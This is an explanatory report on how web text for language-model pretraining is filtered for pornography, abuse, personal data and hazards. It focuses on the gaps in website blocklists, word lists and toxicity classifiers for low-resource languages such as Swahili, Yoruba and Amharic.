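# Missing Harmful-Content Filters in the Training Data of Low-Resource Languages

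## How web text is selected for training, and where harmful content is filtered out

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, is the longest part of training, and the collection is called the pretraining corpus. Much of the corpus comes from the public web, which also contains harmful content, defined here as pornography, abuse and hate, people's private details, and technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers try to filter out this content before training starts.

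Developers built most of their filters for English and a few other high-resource languages. A page in Swahili or Yoruba goes through much the same sequence of programs as an English page, but some of those programs work badly on it, and others have no version for its language.

### Which languages count as low-resource

In this report, a low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets or language tools, however many people speak it. A labelled dataset is a set of texts that people have already sorted, for instance into abusive and harmless, so that a program can learn the difference. Researchers do not agree on a definition of "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers on language technology, found definitions based on money and politics, speakers and experts, data and software, and how much say a community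 has over the technology. Data was the most common criterion, and papers that used it most often meant a lack of labelled text. The shortage of labelled text matters most for filters, because a program that detects abuse usually learns from labelled examples.

Safety researchers often use numerical thresholds to decide which languages count as low-resource. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium, those between 0.01% and 0.1% are low, and those below 0.01% are extremely low. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) notes that two later studies of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to answer requests it should decline) call everything under 0.1% low-resource. Swahili is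 far below that threshold, but Onuoha and her co-authors put it in a middle tier because developers can find more safety data for it than for Hausa. *MUG-Eval* (2025), a test of how well models write in 30 languages, uses a different scheme.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Tier in Lai and colleagues | Tier in *MUG-Eval* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,452 | 45.88% | High | High |
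| Greek | 13 | 0.587% | Medium | Mid |
| Hindi | 602 | 0.159% | Medium | High |
| Bengali | 272 | 0.093% | Low | Mid |
| Swahili | 71 | 0.0077% | Extremely low | Low |

Greek has 13 million speakers and Hindi has 602 million, but Greek's share of the web is almost four times Hindi's. These shares also change from one crawl to the next. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports shares of 0.20% for Hindi and 0.0009% for Yoruba in a crawl from early 2025. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that, because shares change, "low-resourced" describes a language's state at a given time rather than a property of the language.

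The 0.1% line is useful for comparing studies, but calculating a language's share requires identifying the language of each page, which also matters for filtering. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) recommends the amount of Common Crawl text as a better gauge than the size of a language's Wikipedia, but only if the language identification is correct, a condition that is hard to meet for small languages.

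### A Swahili page on its way into a corpus

If the replies in a Swahili forum thread about football turn nasty and one poster gives out another's e-mail address, would any of the thread end up in a model's training data?

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) notes that many developers do not disclose how they prepare their data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) published their pipeline in *FineWeb2*, with the code and a corpus covering 1,868 combinations of language and script, so this section can follow that pipeline.

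First, a program called a crawler visits web pages and saves copies. Common Crawl's archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages, and FineWeb2 draws on 96 earlier archives, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024. The pipeline then drops any page whose web address is on a blocklist of adult sites. This check happens before the text is extracted, so it runs the same way for every language, though a site's language may well affect whether anyone ever added it to the list. A program called trafilatura then strips out the code from each remaining page and keeps the text.

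Language identification comes next, and every later step depends on it. The classifier, GlotLID, assigns each page one of about 1,880 language labels and a confidence score. Pages in a language without its own label are either discarded or mislabeled as another language.

The pipeline must also set a minimum score. An earlier corpus, mC4, required 0.7 for every language, and another, CC-100, required 0.5. Penedo and colleagues trained small test models on data cut off at different scores and found that no single number suited all languages. Arabic and Russian did best with cut-offs above 0.8. Swahili did best at around 0.3, and even that low bar removed almost 65% of the pages with a Swahili label. So they let each language's own scores set the cut-off:

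threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

The threshold is the language's median score minus one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), limited to between 0.3 and 0.9. If our thread, with its slang and stray English, scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.3 keeps it in, but a fixed threshold of 0.7 would remove it.

A second difficulty is that some languages have far more web pages than others. For example, if a small language had 1,000 pages and a large related language had 10 million, an identifier that mistook one in a thousand of the larger language's pages for the smaller language would add 10,000 wrong pages to the 1,000 real ones. About 91% of the small language's subset would then be in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report that false matches sometimes do account for more than 90% of the data for such languages. To remove them, they compiled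 lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others, and discarded pages that contained none of these words unless the web address pointed to the language. About a third of the languages needed this filter. Tests of identifiers on real web text are still incomplete. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark for such tests, covers 109 languages, a small fraction of those in FineWeb2.

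The pipeline then removes near-duplicates by finding documents that share many five-word sequences and keeping one from each cluster. It also records the size of each cluster, because the FineWeb2 recipe later repeats some documents up to ten times, favouring cluster sizes that the quality filters seldom reject. The repetition is not adjusted for harmful content, so abusive pages in the favoured groups are repeated too.

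Quality filtering uses crude signs of bad text: heavy repetition, odd word lengths, and too few lines that end in punctuation. It also requires at least two stop words, which are very common words (like "the" in English) that appear in almost any real prose. For some languages, the team's sources, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English that many of the supposed stop words were English, and the team had to correct for this. None of these rules checks for harm, so a fluent insult passes as easily as any other fluent text.

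Harmful-content filtering has no single place in the pipeline because the order of the steps varies. Wang and colleagues describe the usual sequence as quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering. The FineWeb2 team deduplicated early so that it could test filters on a stable set of documents. In *HPLT 3.0*, another large multilingual corpus, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) add notes on quality and personal data to each document before the final selection. Blocklists tend to come at the start, and tools that need the text, and often the language label, come later.

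In the case of our thread, the developer applies filters for personal data and abuse after picking up the finished corpus. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes an open model by EPFL, ETH Zurich and partners that was trained on multilingual web text from FineWeb2. The team masked e-mail addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers by searching for their typical patterns. It also trained classifiers to detect abuse in nine languages, not including Swahili. The thread therefore goes into training with the poster's e-mail address masked but the insults still in it.

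### The tools, and how to measure them

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual filters for toxic text into those based on web addresses, words and classifiers. Personal data and dangerous knowledge need separate tools.

A website blocklist targets pornography by removing or tagging every page from a listed domain. A word list does the same to any page that contains certain terms, most of them sexual or abusive. Developers use a toxicity classifier, which is a trained model, to score how likely a text is to be abusive, hateful or obscene. A personal-data filter finds and masks names, addresses, numbers and other identifying details. A hazard filter removes text that would be useful for causing mass harm, such as information about weapons.

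Precision and recall measure how well these filters work. Precision is the share of removed texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter removes. Suppose a Swahili corpus has 10,000 pages, 100 of them abusive, and a filter removes 80 pages, 60 of them abusive. The filter's precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. A filter with low precision discards ordinary text, which is a greater loss for languages that have little text, and a filter with low recall leaves abuse in the training data. Recall is harder to measure because someone who reads Swahili has to check the pages that the filter kept.

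### Three ways for a filter to fail

The simplest failure is that no filter exists for the language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they applied no quality or toxicity filtering beyond the 20 most high-resource languages, because the amount of available text drops off so quickly. FineWeb2 covers 1,811 languages, so roughly 1,790 were included without either kind of filtering. However, in 70% of FineWeb2's subsets, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, where a toxicity classifier would presumably find less to remove. Exposure to harmful content is likely greater for languages such as Swahili, which have enough speakers online to produce forum threads but no classifier to check them. Some languages above the 0.1% line also lack a toxicity classifier. The nine languages that have one do not include Japanese or Russian, even though Russian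 had the second-largest share of Common Crawl in Lai and colleagues' table.

Even where a filter exists, it can be inaccurate. Arnett and colleagues ran a classifier made for modern web text on a corpus of mostly old books and newspapers. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters, and it reacted to words like "fear" and "army" in harmless passages. The mismatch was in period and genre, so the result is not direct evidence about Swahili. But it shows how a classifier can depend on surface features of the text it learned from, and nearly all of those features change in a new language.

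A filter can also fail because its threshold was set for another language. It may rank pages sensibly but still put the cut-off in the wrong place, as mC4's uniform 0.7 threshold would for Swahili language identification. Toxicity filters have the same problem. The Apertus team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. In a corpus of 10,000 pages, 100 of them abusive, that rule would remove 500 pages, so even a perfect ranking would give a precision of only 20%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pages were abusive, the rule could catch at most half of them. This failure is probably the easiest to repair, since a modest sample of labelled pages may be enough to adjust the threshold, whereas a missing classifier needs a whole training set.

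Errors in language identification can cause any of these failures, because the language label determines which filter is applied to a page. When speakers checked samples from Oepen and colleagues' corpus, they found that a sizeable part of the Asturian subset was in another language, often Spanish. In a pipeline like that of Apertus, an abusive Spanish page labelled as Asturian would bypass the Spanish toxicity classifier and go unfiltered, since Asturian has no classifier. The reverse error can send a harmless page in a small language to a classifier that was not trained on that language.

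### Filtering and refusal are separate protections

Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers add post-training, in which the model learns from much smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests, a behaviour called refusal. Post-training can cover far fewer languages than pretraining. Apertus used 1,811 languages in pretraining and 149 in post-training.

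Filtering training data limits what a model can learn, so a model without refusal training might try to answer a dangerous question but do it badly. Refusal training teaches a model to decline such questions, but if its data was unfiltered, anyone who gets past the refusal can still reach the harmful knowledge. Arnett and colleagues argue that data filtering matters most for models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, because the developer cannot place a guard model (a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs for harm) between such a model and its users.

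This separation makes it hard to tell why a model refuses harmful requests only weakly in Swahili. The cause may be unfiltered Swahili text in pretraining or too few Swahili examples in post-training. The model may also have learned the dangerous content in its answer from English pages and only translated it into Swahili.

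## Website blocklists and lists of banned words

Website blocklists and word lists are the simplest filters for pornography and abuse. Neither needs labelled examples, so a developer could in principle use them in languages that have no toxicity classifier. But a list catches only the sites or words that somebody has added to it, and the two best-known public lists come from a French university and an American stock-image company.

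### Blocking a whole website

The French list is UT1, a set of blocklists from Toulouse Capitole University, sorted by themes such as adult sites, gambling and blogs. Schools commonly use it to control which sites pupils can open. According to Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, people contribute addresses, and programs find more through search engines, known indexes and the sites already listed. The maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week. Abadji and colleagues put the adult list at about 3.7 million records, and Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, give 3.5 million domains.

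Each theme has a list of whole domains and a list of individual addresses. The second list is for sites like social networks, where a minority of users post adult material. Because the program checks only a page's address, one entry covers a big international pornography site with menus in forty languages.

UT1 is probably less complete for sites that only Amharic or Khmer speakers visit. A French school has little reason to report a Khmer site, and a program that starts from known addresses will mostly find sites that those addresses lead to. This is an inference from how the list grows, not a measurement.

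To find out how much pornography a blocklist misses, someone who speaks the language has to read a sample of the pages it did not match. Suppose UT1 matches 20 pages in an Amharic subset of 100,000. The Amharic web might have little pornography, or the list might miss most of it. If an Amharic speaker read 1,000 of the unmatched pages and found that five were pornographic, the list would have missed about 500 in the whole subset, and its recall would be at most 20 out of 520, or about 4%.

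Abadji and colleagues did part of this check in French, which should be one of UT1's better languages. While building a new version of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl, they found that UT1 matched 32,870 of its 52,037,098 French documents, or about one in 1,600. They read the first 100 matches, a small and non-random sample, and judged 77 to be pornographic, for a precision of 77%. They did not estimate recall but suspected it was poor, because auditors had found a larger proportion of adult content in an earlier version of OSCAR. That comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different versions of the corpus and different methods, but if UT1 does miss much of the adult content in French, there is little reason to expect it to do better in Khmer.

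### Why OSCAR and GlotCC tag pages and leave them in

Most of the 23 French pages that UT1 wrongly matched came from sites that did not belong on the list. Abadji and colleagues suppose that those addresses had once hosted adult sites and later changed hands. Two of the 23 pages came from LGBTQ+ sites. To gauge the extent of this problem, the team searched the matches for tetu.com, the site of the French LGBTQ+ magazine *Têtu*, and found 1,063 documents, 3.2% of all French documents labelled adult. The 77 correct matches included educational pages that used explicit language but were well written, which a developer might want to keep.

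One wrong entry can do this much damage because a blocklist applies to whole domains. In French, losing 1,063 documents out of 52 million hardly changes the amount of text, though it does change how the corpus represents gay people. In a language with much less text, it could change both. The same version of OSCAR has only 12,393 documents in Afrikaans, so a mistake of the same size would remove 8.6% of them.

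For this reason, OSCAR keeps the matched pages and tags them "adult" so that users can decide whether to remove them. Kargaran and colleagues do the same in GlotCC, a corpus with 1,275 combinations of language and script, and give UT1's false positives as their main reason. They also tag religious sites, since almost all the web text in some minority languages is religious.

Tagging pages instead of deleting them makes mistakes reversible, which matters most where text is scarce. However, tags protect a model only if the people who train it act on them. Tagging also doesn't improve recall, because a pornographic page that UT1 misses looks the same as any other untagged page.

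### The list that mC4 used

A word-list filter checks a page's text, so it can catch abuse on an ordinary forum that no blocklist would include. The best-known example in multilingual training is the filter for mC4, a corpus in 101 languages that Google built to train its mT5 model. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, removed every page containing a word on LDNOOBW, a public list of "bad words".

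Shutterstock wrote its *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (LDNOOBW) to keep certain words out of the suggestions that appear when people search for images. The company included words for things it wouldn't want to suggest that people look at, and it admits that this judgment is subjective and varies between cultures. The test is sensible for search suggestions but strange for training data, where the same words may be appropriate on a page about sexual health or in a report of a trial.

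A copy of the list with a copyright line of 2012–2020 has 28 files. French and Canadian French have separate files, so the files cover 27 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. Klingon and Kabyle, a language of Algeria, are not in mC4. That leaves 25 of mC4's 101 languages with a list and 76 without one. The 76 include large languages such as Vietnamese, Indonesian and Romanian. They also include Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic, Khmer and every South Asian language in the corpus except Hindi.

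Xue and colleagues do not explain what happened to pages in those 76 languages, but two other documents make the answer fairly clear. Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, hosts a copy of the cleaning script for C4, mC4's English predecessor. The word list in that script is optional, and without one the program skips the check and keeps the page. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), who later revised mC4, write in *UniMax* that they removed a term from the lists if it filtered out too many documents "from the language in question", which suggests that each list applied only to its own language. A Yoruba page therefore most likely went into mC4 without any check of its words. Running all the lists on every page would have been of little more use, since it would have checked the Yoruba page for obscenities in languages such as Polish and Turkish.

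### Half of the training examples had no word list

Measured by pages, the gap looks small. Adding up the page counts that Xue and colleagues give for each language, the 25 languages with a list account for about 93% of mC4. But a model does not see languages in proportion to their pages. Developers deliberately show it more of the small languages, so that it learns them at all. Xue and colleagues chose examples from each language L with a probability that followed this rule:

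p(L) ∝ |L|^0.3

Here |L| is the number of pages in the language. Raising it to the power of 0.3 shrinks the differences between languages. English has roughly 60,000 times as many pages as Yoruba in mC4, but mT5's training used only about 28 times as many English examples as Yoruba ones.

| Languages in mC4 | Share of pages | Share of mT5's training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 with a word list | about 93% | about 50% |
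| 76 without one, plus romanized subsets | about 7% | about 50% |

So about half of the text used to train mT5 came from languages without a word list. The filter covered only about half of the training text, even though it seems to cover nearly the whole corpus. This does not mean that half of the training text was harmful, or even that those languages had more harmful pages than English.

The rule also makes the model reread pages in small languages. Chung and colleagues calculated that, with mT5's settings and a budget of a trillion tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), the model would read text in the smallest languages more than 100 times. They warn that repetition makes a model more likely to memorize private or sensitive content. An abusive Yoruba page that stays in the corpus is therefore likely to have far more influence than an equally abusive English page that the English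 list misses.

### How much a word list removes

English C4 exists in versions with and without the word filter, which shows how much a list removes. According to the dataset's documentation on Hugging Face, the training part has 393.4 million documents without the filter and 364.9 million with it, so the list removed 28.5 million documents, or 7.3%. The files shrank by about 20%, from 380 to 305 gigabytes, so the removed documents were on average about three times as long as the ones that stayed.

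Some of this difference comes from how the filter works. It removes any page that contains a listed word, and a longer page is more likely to contain one. If each word of innocent text had a one in 50,000 chance of matching the list, the filter would remove 0.6% of innocent pages with 300 words and almost 6% of those with 3,000 words. Long documents are often more useful for training, and losing them does the most harm to small languages.

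Dodge et al. (2021) examined the text filtered out of C4 and found that the word list also disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* shows pictures of birds, plants and animals that the filter would erase from C4 because of their names.

### Why a list misses a word

Whether a list catches a word depends on how the program matches it. The C4 script matches a listed term only when the character on each side is something other than the letters a to z, such as a space or a comma. This stops it from finding a short obscenity inside a longer English word, but it also means that the list must include every form of a word that people use.

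Listing every form of a banned word takes little work in English, since most nouns have two forms. Swahili nouns change at the front. *Mjinga* means "fool" and *wajinga* means "fools", so a list that has only the singular will miss the plural. Verbs are harder to list, because Swahili puts the subject, the tense and the object into a single word. The verb stem for "insult" is *tukana*, and "he insulted me" is *alinitukana*. A script that matches only whole words would not find *tukana* there, because the letter before it is an *i*. A single verb can take so many combinations of prefixes that nobody could write them all out by hand.

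Spelling adds a further difficulty when people write a language in two scripts. Hindi is usually written in Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters, and mC4 has a separate subset of about 600,000 such pages. The mild insult बेवकूफ़, meaning "fool", has no fixed Latin spelling. Writers choose between *v* and *w*, keep or drop the *a* in the middle, and use either *u* or *oo*. These choices alone give eight versions, from *bevakuf* to *bewkoof*, and a list in Devanagari misses all of them. Even in Devanagari, some writers leave out the dot under the last letter, and a program that looks for exact matches would treat the result as a different word.

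### Why a list catches an innocent word

The rule about the letters a to z makes sense only for English. If a developer ran the same script on French text with the insult *con* on the list, it would flag *conçu* ("designed"), because it treats *ç* as a break between words and matches *con* as a whole word. The script would split many Yoruba words in the same way, because Yoruba constantly uses *ẹ*, *ọ* and *ṣ* and marks tone with accents.

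Word lists have a more basic problem in Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, so a filter can match a banned word inside a longer, unrelated one. The character 干 can be a vulgar verb in Chinese, but it also appears in 干净 ("clean") and 饼干 ("biscuit"). A list that included 干 on its own would remove harmless pages such as recipes and soap advertisements.

When Chung and colleagues revised the mC4 corpus, they dropped every term from its list of banned words that had removed more than 10% of a language's documents. These terms were in Chinese or Japanese and matched parts of common, harmless words. Dropping them more than doubled the size of the Chinese subset, so for two years a few bad entries had been removing more than half of the Chinese text that would otherwise have passed the filter.

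The mistake got into a widely used corpus even though Chinese has a huge number of readers and many of the world's language researchers. Khmer and Lao are also written without spaces, and a similar mistake in a new Khmer list might well go unnoticed for longer. The 10% rule would help, because people can apply it without being able to read the language. But it catches only the largest errors, so a term that wrongly removes 9% of a language's text stays on the list.

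Chung and colleagues also changed the filter to let through a random 0.1% of pages with listed words. They reasoned that a model with no exposure to such words would be worse at tasks like detecting abuse. In a language without a list, all pages with such words presumably get through.

### Longer lists for more languages

The largest effort to close the gap came from machine translation. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) published Toxicity-200, a set of word lists for 200 languages, alongside a translation model from Meta. They made the lists by combining automatic methods with human evaluation, and used them to detect when the model adds an offensive word that was not in the original sentence. This is easier than filtering a corpus, because the translation can be compared with the original. If an insult appears only in the translation, the translation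 is probably wrong. A web page has no original to compare with, and the same word there could be an attack, a quotation or part of a complaint about abuse.

Even so, 200 languages is about eight times as many as LDNOOBW covers, and the lists are public, so a developer could apply them to a corpus with little effort. But a list for a language like Swahili still needs the inflected forms, and someone has to read samples of the text it removes and keeps.

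The text of IndicCorp v2, a corpus of Indian languages, was filtered with word lists in 17 languages, which reduced it from 23.1 to 20.9 billion tokens, a loss of 9.5%. Romanized versions of the lists also catch Hindi written in Latin letters, at least in the spellings the lists include. The size of the loss does not show how good the lists are, because it could come from a lot of offensive text or from a few ambiguous words. As the Chinese case shows, only an inspection of the individual terms can tell the two apart.

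Volunteers have also extended the Shutterstock list. Hugging Face's *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2* merges word lists from around the web into one of more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compilers ask native speakers to review the lists, so developers should treat them as a first draft. The merged lists also keep any mistakes from the older ones.

### What recent corpora use

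The newer multilingual corpora have mostly kept the blocklists. In 2025, FineWeb2 applied its list of adult sites to every language but had no rule against offensive words, and HPLT 3.0 attached notes to its documents, much as OSCAR and GlotCC do.

| Corpus | Type of list | Languages with a list | What happens to a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 (2020) | Words (LDNOOBW) | 25 of 101 | Removed |
| mC4 as revised by Chung and colleagues | Words (LDNOOBW, minus the worst terms) | Those with an LDNOOBW list | Removed, except for a random 0.1% |
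| OSCAR 22.01 | Websites (UT1) | All | Tagged |
| IndicCorp v2 | Words | 17 | Removed |
| GlotCC (2024) | Websites (UT1) | All | Tagged |
| FineWeb2 (2025) | Websites (adult sites) | All | Removed |

"All" in the table means the program checks the address of every page, not that the list includes adult sites in every language.

A website blocklist takes little compute to run across many languages, requires no knowledge of their grammar, and cannot mistake a harmless word for an obscenity. But it is aimed at pornography and removes very little abuse, most of which appears on ordinary sites. For the 1,800 or so languages in Apertus without a toxicity classifier, FineWeb2's list of adult sites was therefore the main protection against pornography, and there was almost no protection against abuse.

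## Toxicity classifiers and the languages they cover

A word list treats every use of a word alike, whether the writer is insulting someone or reporting an insult. A toxicity classifier can use the rest of the text to tell these apart, because it learns from examples that people or other models have labelled as toxic or harmless. Few languages have such labels, and each labelled set defines toxicity differently. A classifier that does well on short comments may also fail badly on web pages.

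### How labelled examples become a filter

To filter a corpus with a classifier, developers first gather labelled examples. A program then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. A second program learns from the labels how to combine those numbers into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Finally, the developers choose a threshold and remove every text that scores above it.

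*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an early open example of toxicity filtering, which covers only English. The team cleaned the web pages in their three-trillion-token corpus with two detectors, one for hate and one for sexually explicit or otherwise "not safe for work" text. Both use fastText, a simple tool that represents words as numbers, averages them across a text and computes a score from the average. The team trained the detectors on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a 2017 collection of comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages. They scored each sentence separately and deleted only those that scored too high, keeping the rest of the page. Soldaini and colleagues limited Dolma to English partly because the methods for cleaning English text are better known, and they acknowledge that this reinforces the treatment of English as the default language.

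Developers choose simple tools like fastText because they are fast. *Perplexed by Quality* (Jansen, Tong and colleagues, 2022) reports that fastText took 42 seconds to classify a gigabyte of web text, while DistilBERT, a compact language model that reads words in context, took about six and a half hours. At those speeds, fastText would finish the 3.2-terabyte English part of the paper's corpus, OSCAR, in a day and a half, and DistilBERT would need more than two years on the same equipment.

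### Nine languages out of 1,811

Hernández-Cano and colleagues had far more computing power for Apertus and used a more capable design. XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in about 100 languages, produces an embedding of each document, and a small two-layer neural network turns the embedding into a toxicity score. The team trained a separate network for each of nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese), using equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples for each. They held back a tenth of the examples for testing and kept the most accurate version of each network. They then scored the web documents in each language and removed the 5% with the highest scores.

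XLM-RoBERTa was also trained on Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, so the Apertus team could have produced embeddings for those languages too, but it lacked labels. Its labels came mostly from ToxicCommons, a dataset by Arnett and colleagues at the French company PleIAs. The dataset covers Latin and eight living languages. Apertus has classifiers for those eight living languages and Chinese, so the supply of labels probably determined which languages got a classifier.

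For Chinese, the team added comments from another dataset, which marks only toxicity related to sexuality. The Chinese network therefore had no Chinese examples of racist or religious abuse to learn from, and it may well give low scores to pages that contain such abuse.

For 20 large languages, a separate quality classifier kept the third of documents it scored as most structured and informative, which may have removed some abuse as a side effect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that toxic content was also removed from this set, but they describe toxicity classifiers for only nine languages. The smaller languages had neither kind of classifier, so they kept a random third of the documents to keep these languages' share of the data from growing relative to the filtered ones. Random sampling removes harmless and abusive pages at the same rate, so the share of abuse in the Swahili subset stayed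 about the same, and the Swahili football thread had roughly a one in three chance of reaching the model regardless of its insults.

The team did not run the toxicity classifier on much of the English text either. It left out FineWeb-Edu, the main source of English web pages in the first third of the larger model's training. But another classifier had already selected FineWeb-Edu's pages for their educational content, while the Swahili pages had no comparable check.

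### Labels made from old books and newspapers

ToxicCommons contains two million passages, mostly from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. Each passage has a score from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: racial or origin-based bias, gender or sexuality-based bias, religious bias, disability bias, and violence and abuse. A 1 means the text implies a bias or hints at violence, and a 3 means it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.

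Arnett and colleagues used only 15 human-labelled passages to compare three language models and refine the labelling instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the human labels best, so they had it label the rest. They then trained their own classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of the passages Llama had labelled. Celadon scores 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

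Celadon's test results show that plain accuracy can be misleading. Celadon gave the right disability score to 98.5% of the test passages, but about 98% of the passages in its training set scored 0 in that category, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well. Arnett and colleagues therefore also report a weighted accuracy that accounts for the rarity of higher scores, which was between 70% and 75% in all five categories. Both measures compare Celadon's scores with Llama's, because no person had labelled the test passages.

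The Apertus team (Hernández-Cano and colleagues) used the labels without Celadon and set a much lower threshold for toxicity. Arnett and colleagues count a passage as non-toxic if its five scores add up to 3 or less and no single score is 3. The Apertus team had so few toxic examples that it counted any total above 0 as toxic. A passage that scores 1 for violence and 0 for everything else is therefore toxic under the Apertus rule but not under the one Arnett and colleagues use.

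This choice matters because Llama reacted strongly to any description of violent events. In Celadon's training set, about half of the passages scored above 0 in some category, and 36% did so for violence. So roughly seven in ten of the passages that Apertus would count as toxic involve violence, and some of them are probably old reports of battles and crimes. A network trained on such examples could give a high score to a modern article about a massacre.

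### What a 5% cut removes

Suppose a language has 100,000 documents, so a 5% cut removes 5,000. The table shows the best possible results, which assume a classifier that ranks every toxic document above every harmless one.

| Toxic documents | Harmless documents removed | Toxic documents left in | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (0.5%) | 4,500 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
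| 8,000 (8%) | 0 | 3,000 | 100% | 62.5% |

In general, if p is the share of documents that are toxic and c is the share that the filter removes, then:

precision ≤ min(1, p/c)

recall ≤ min(1, c/p)

A real classifier also makes ranking mistakes. If the 5,000 documents removed in the first row included only 400 of the 500 toxic ones, precision would fall to 8% and recall to 80%.

Which row applies to a language depends partly on the definition of "toxic". Under the Apertus rule, a short mention of a murder may count, and toxic pages could easily make up more than 5% of a news-heavy corpus, so the cut would leave many of them in. Under the more lenient PleIAs rule, toxic pages might be rare, in which case most of the removed pages would be harmless.

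Removing every document that scores above 0.5 can discard even more text than a percentage cut, which limits the loss in advance. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of toxic documents and 90% of harmless ones. In a corpus with 500 toxic documents out of 100,000, it would flag 450 of them along with 9,950 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the flagged documents would be toxic.

To set a good threshold for a new language, someone has to read pages in it. If 0.5% of the pages are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about five toxic ones, too few to show where the threshold should be. Reading pages that score near the proposed threshold would be more informative.

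### How accurate classifiers are in different languages

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no accuracy figures in their description of the nine classifiers. Most of the evidence on particular languages comes from tests on social media posts, and researchers usually report it as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues tested a detector based on their Toxicity-200 word lists. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 66.8% in English and 61.6% in French, and was lower in the other languages they tested.

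Classifiers have since done much better in some African languages. For *AfriHate* (2025), Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues collected tweets in 15 languages and had native speakers label each one as hateful (attacking people for an attribute such as ethnicity or religion), abusive (offensive without such an attack) or neutral. They then trained AfroXLMR-76L, a language model adapted to African languages, on all 15 languages at once. The table gives its F1 scores, in percent, for eight of the languages.

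| Language | Hateful tweets in the dataset | F1, hateful | F1, abusive | F1, neutral | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3,974 | 88 | 89 | 91 | 90 |
| Igbo | 251 | 91 | 92 | 81 | 88 |
| Zulu | 147 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 84 |
| Hausa | 343 | 73 | 76 | 85 | 78 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 49 | 70 | 72 | 64 |
| Twi | 443 | 60 | 91 | 40 | 64 |
| Somali | 388 | 33 | 69 | 81 | 61 |
| Yoruba | 150 | 12 | 84 | 82 | 59 |

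These scores come from a single training run and average 74% over the 15 languages. Muhammad and colleagues report a headline average of 78% from five runs, and their headline scores for Yoruba and Twi are about 15 points higher than the averages in the table. That gap looks too large to be due to chance. The headline scores probably give more weight to the larger classes, which would hide the poor result on hateful Yoruba tweets.

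The neutral column is the most useful for judging a corpus filter. If a developer wants to remove both hate and abuse, it doesn't matter whether the classifier confuses the two, so the 12% for hateful Yoruba tweets is less alarming than it looks. The 40% for neutral Twi tweets is worse, because a filter that cannot reliably recognize harmless Twi would either discard a lot of it or let a lot of abuse through.

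Even the Swahili result is weak evidence of how the same classifier would perform on web pages. More than half of the Swahili tweets are hateful or abusive because the researchers searched for such tweets. The share on the web is presumably far lower, so a small error rate on harmless pages would produce more false alarms than correct detections, as in the calculation above. Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models built from their data for automated removal, because of the high risk of false positives, and that native or near-native speakers should stay involved. They mainly have social media posts in mind, but deleting pages from a training corpus is also automated removal, even though it does not silence the writers.

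Test results from smaller datasets are hard to interpret. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) describes a pair of classifiers that need no specialized hardware. They weight each word by how often it appears in a text and how rare it is elsewhere, and learn which words indicate toxicity. In each of several test rounds, the Xhosa classifier correctly identified 16 to 19 toxic sentences. With numbers that small, one sentence can change recall by about five percentage points.

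A classifier's list of supported languages can also be misleading. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) evaluated open classifiers on ten benchmarks in 17 languages. One of them is listed as supporting 102 languages because its underlying language model can read them, but its labels come from Jigsaw's comments, and most of the 102 languages presumably contributed no labelled examples. Another classifier, with labels from a newer dataset, supports nine languages, including Amharic and Hindi. Translating a text before classifying it worked better than classifying the original in 13 of the 16 languages for which the paper compares the two, which suggests that direct classification is still weak in many languages.

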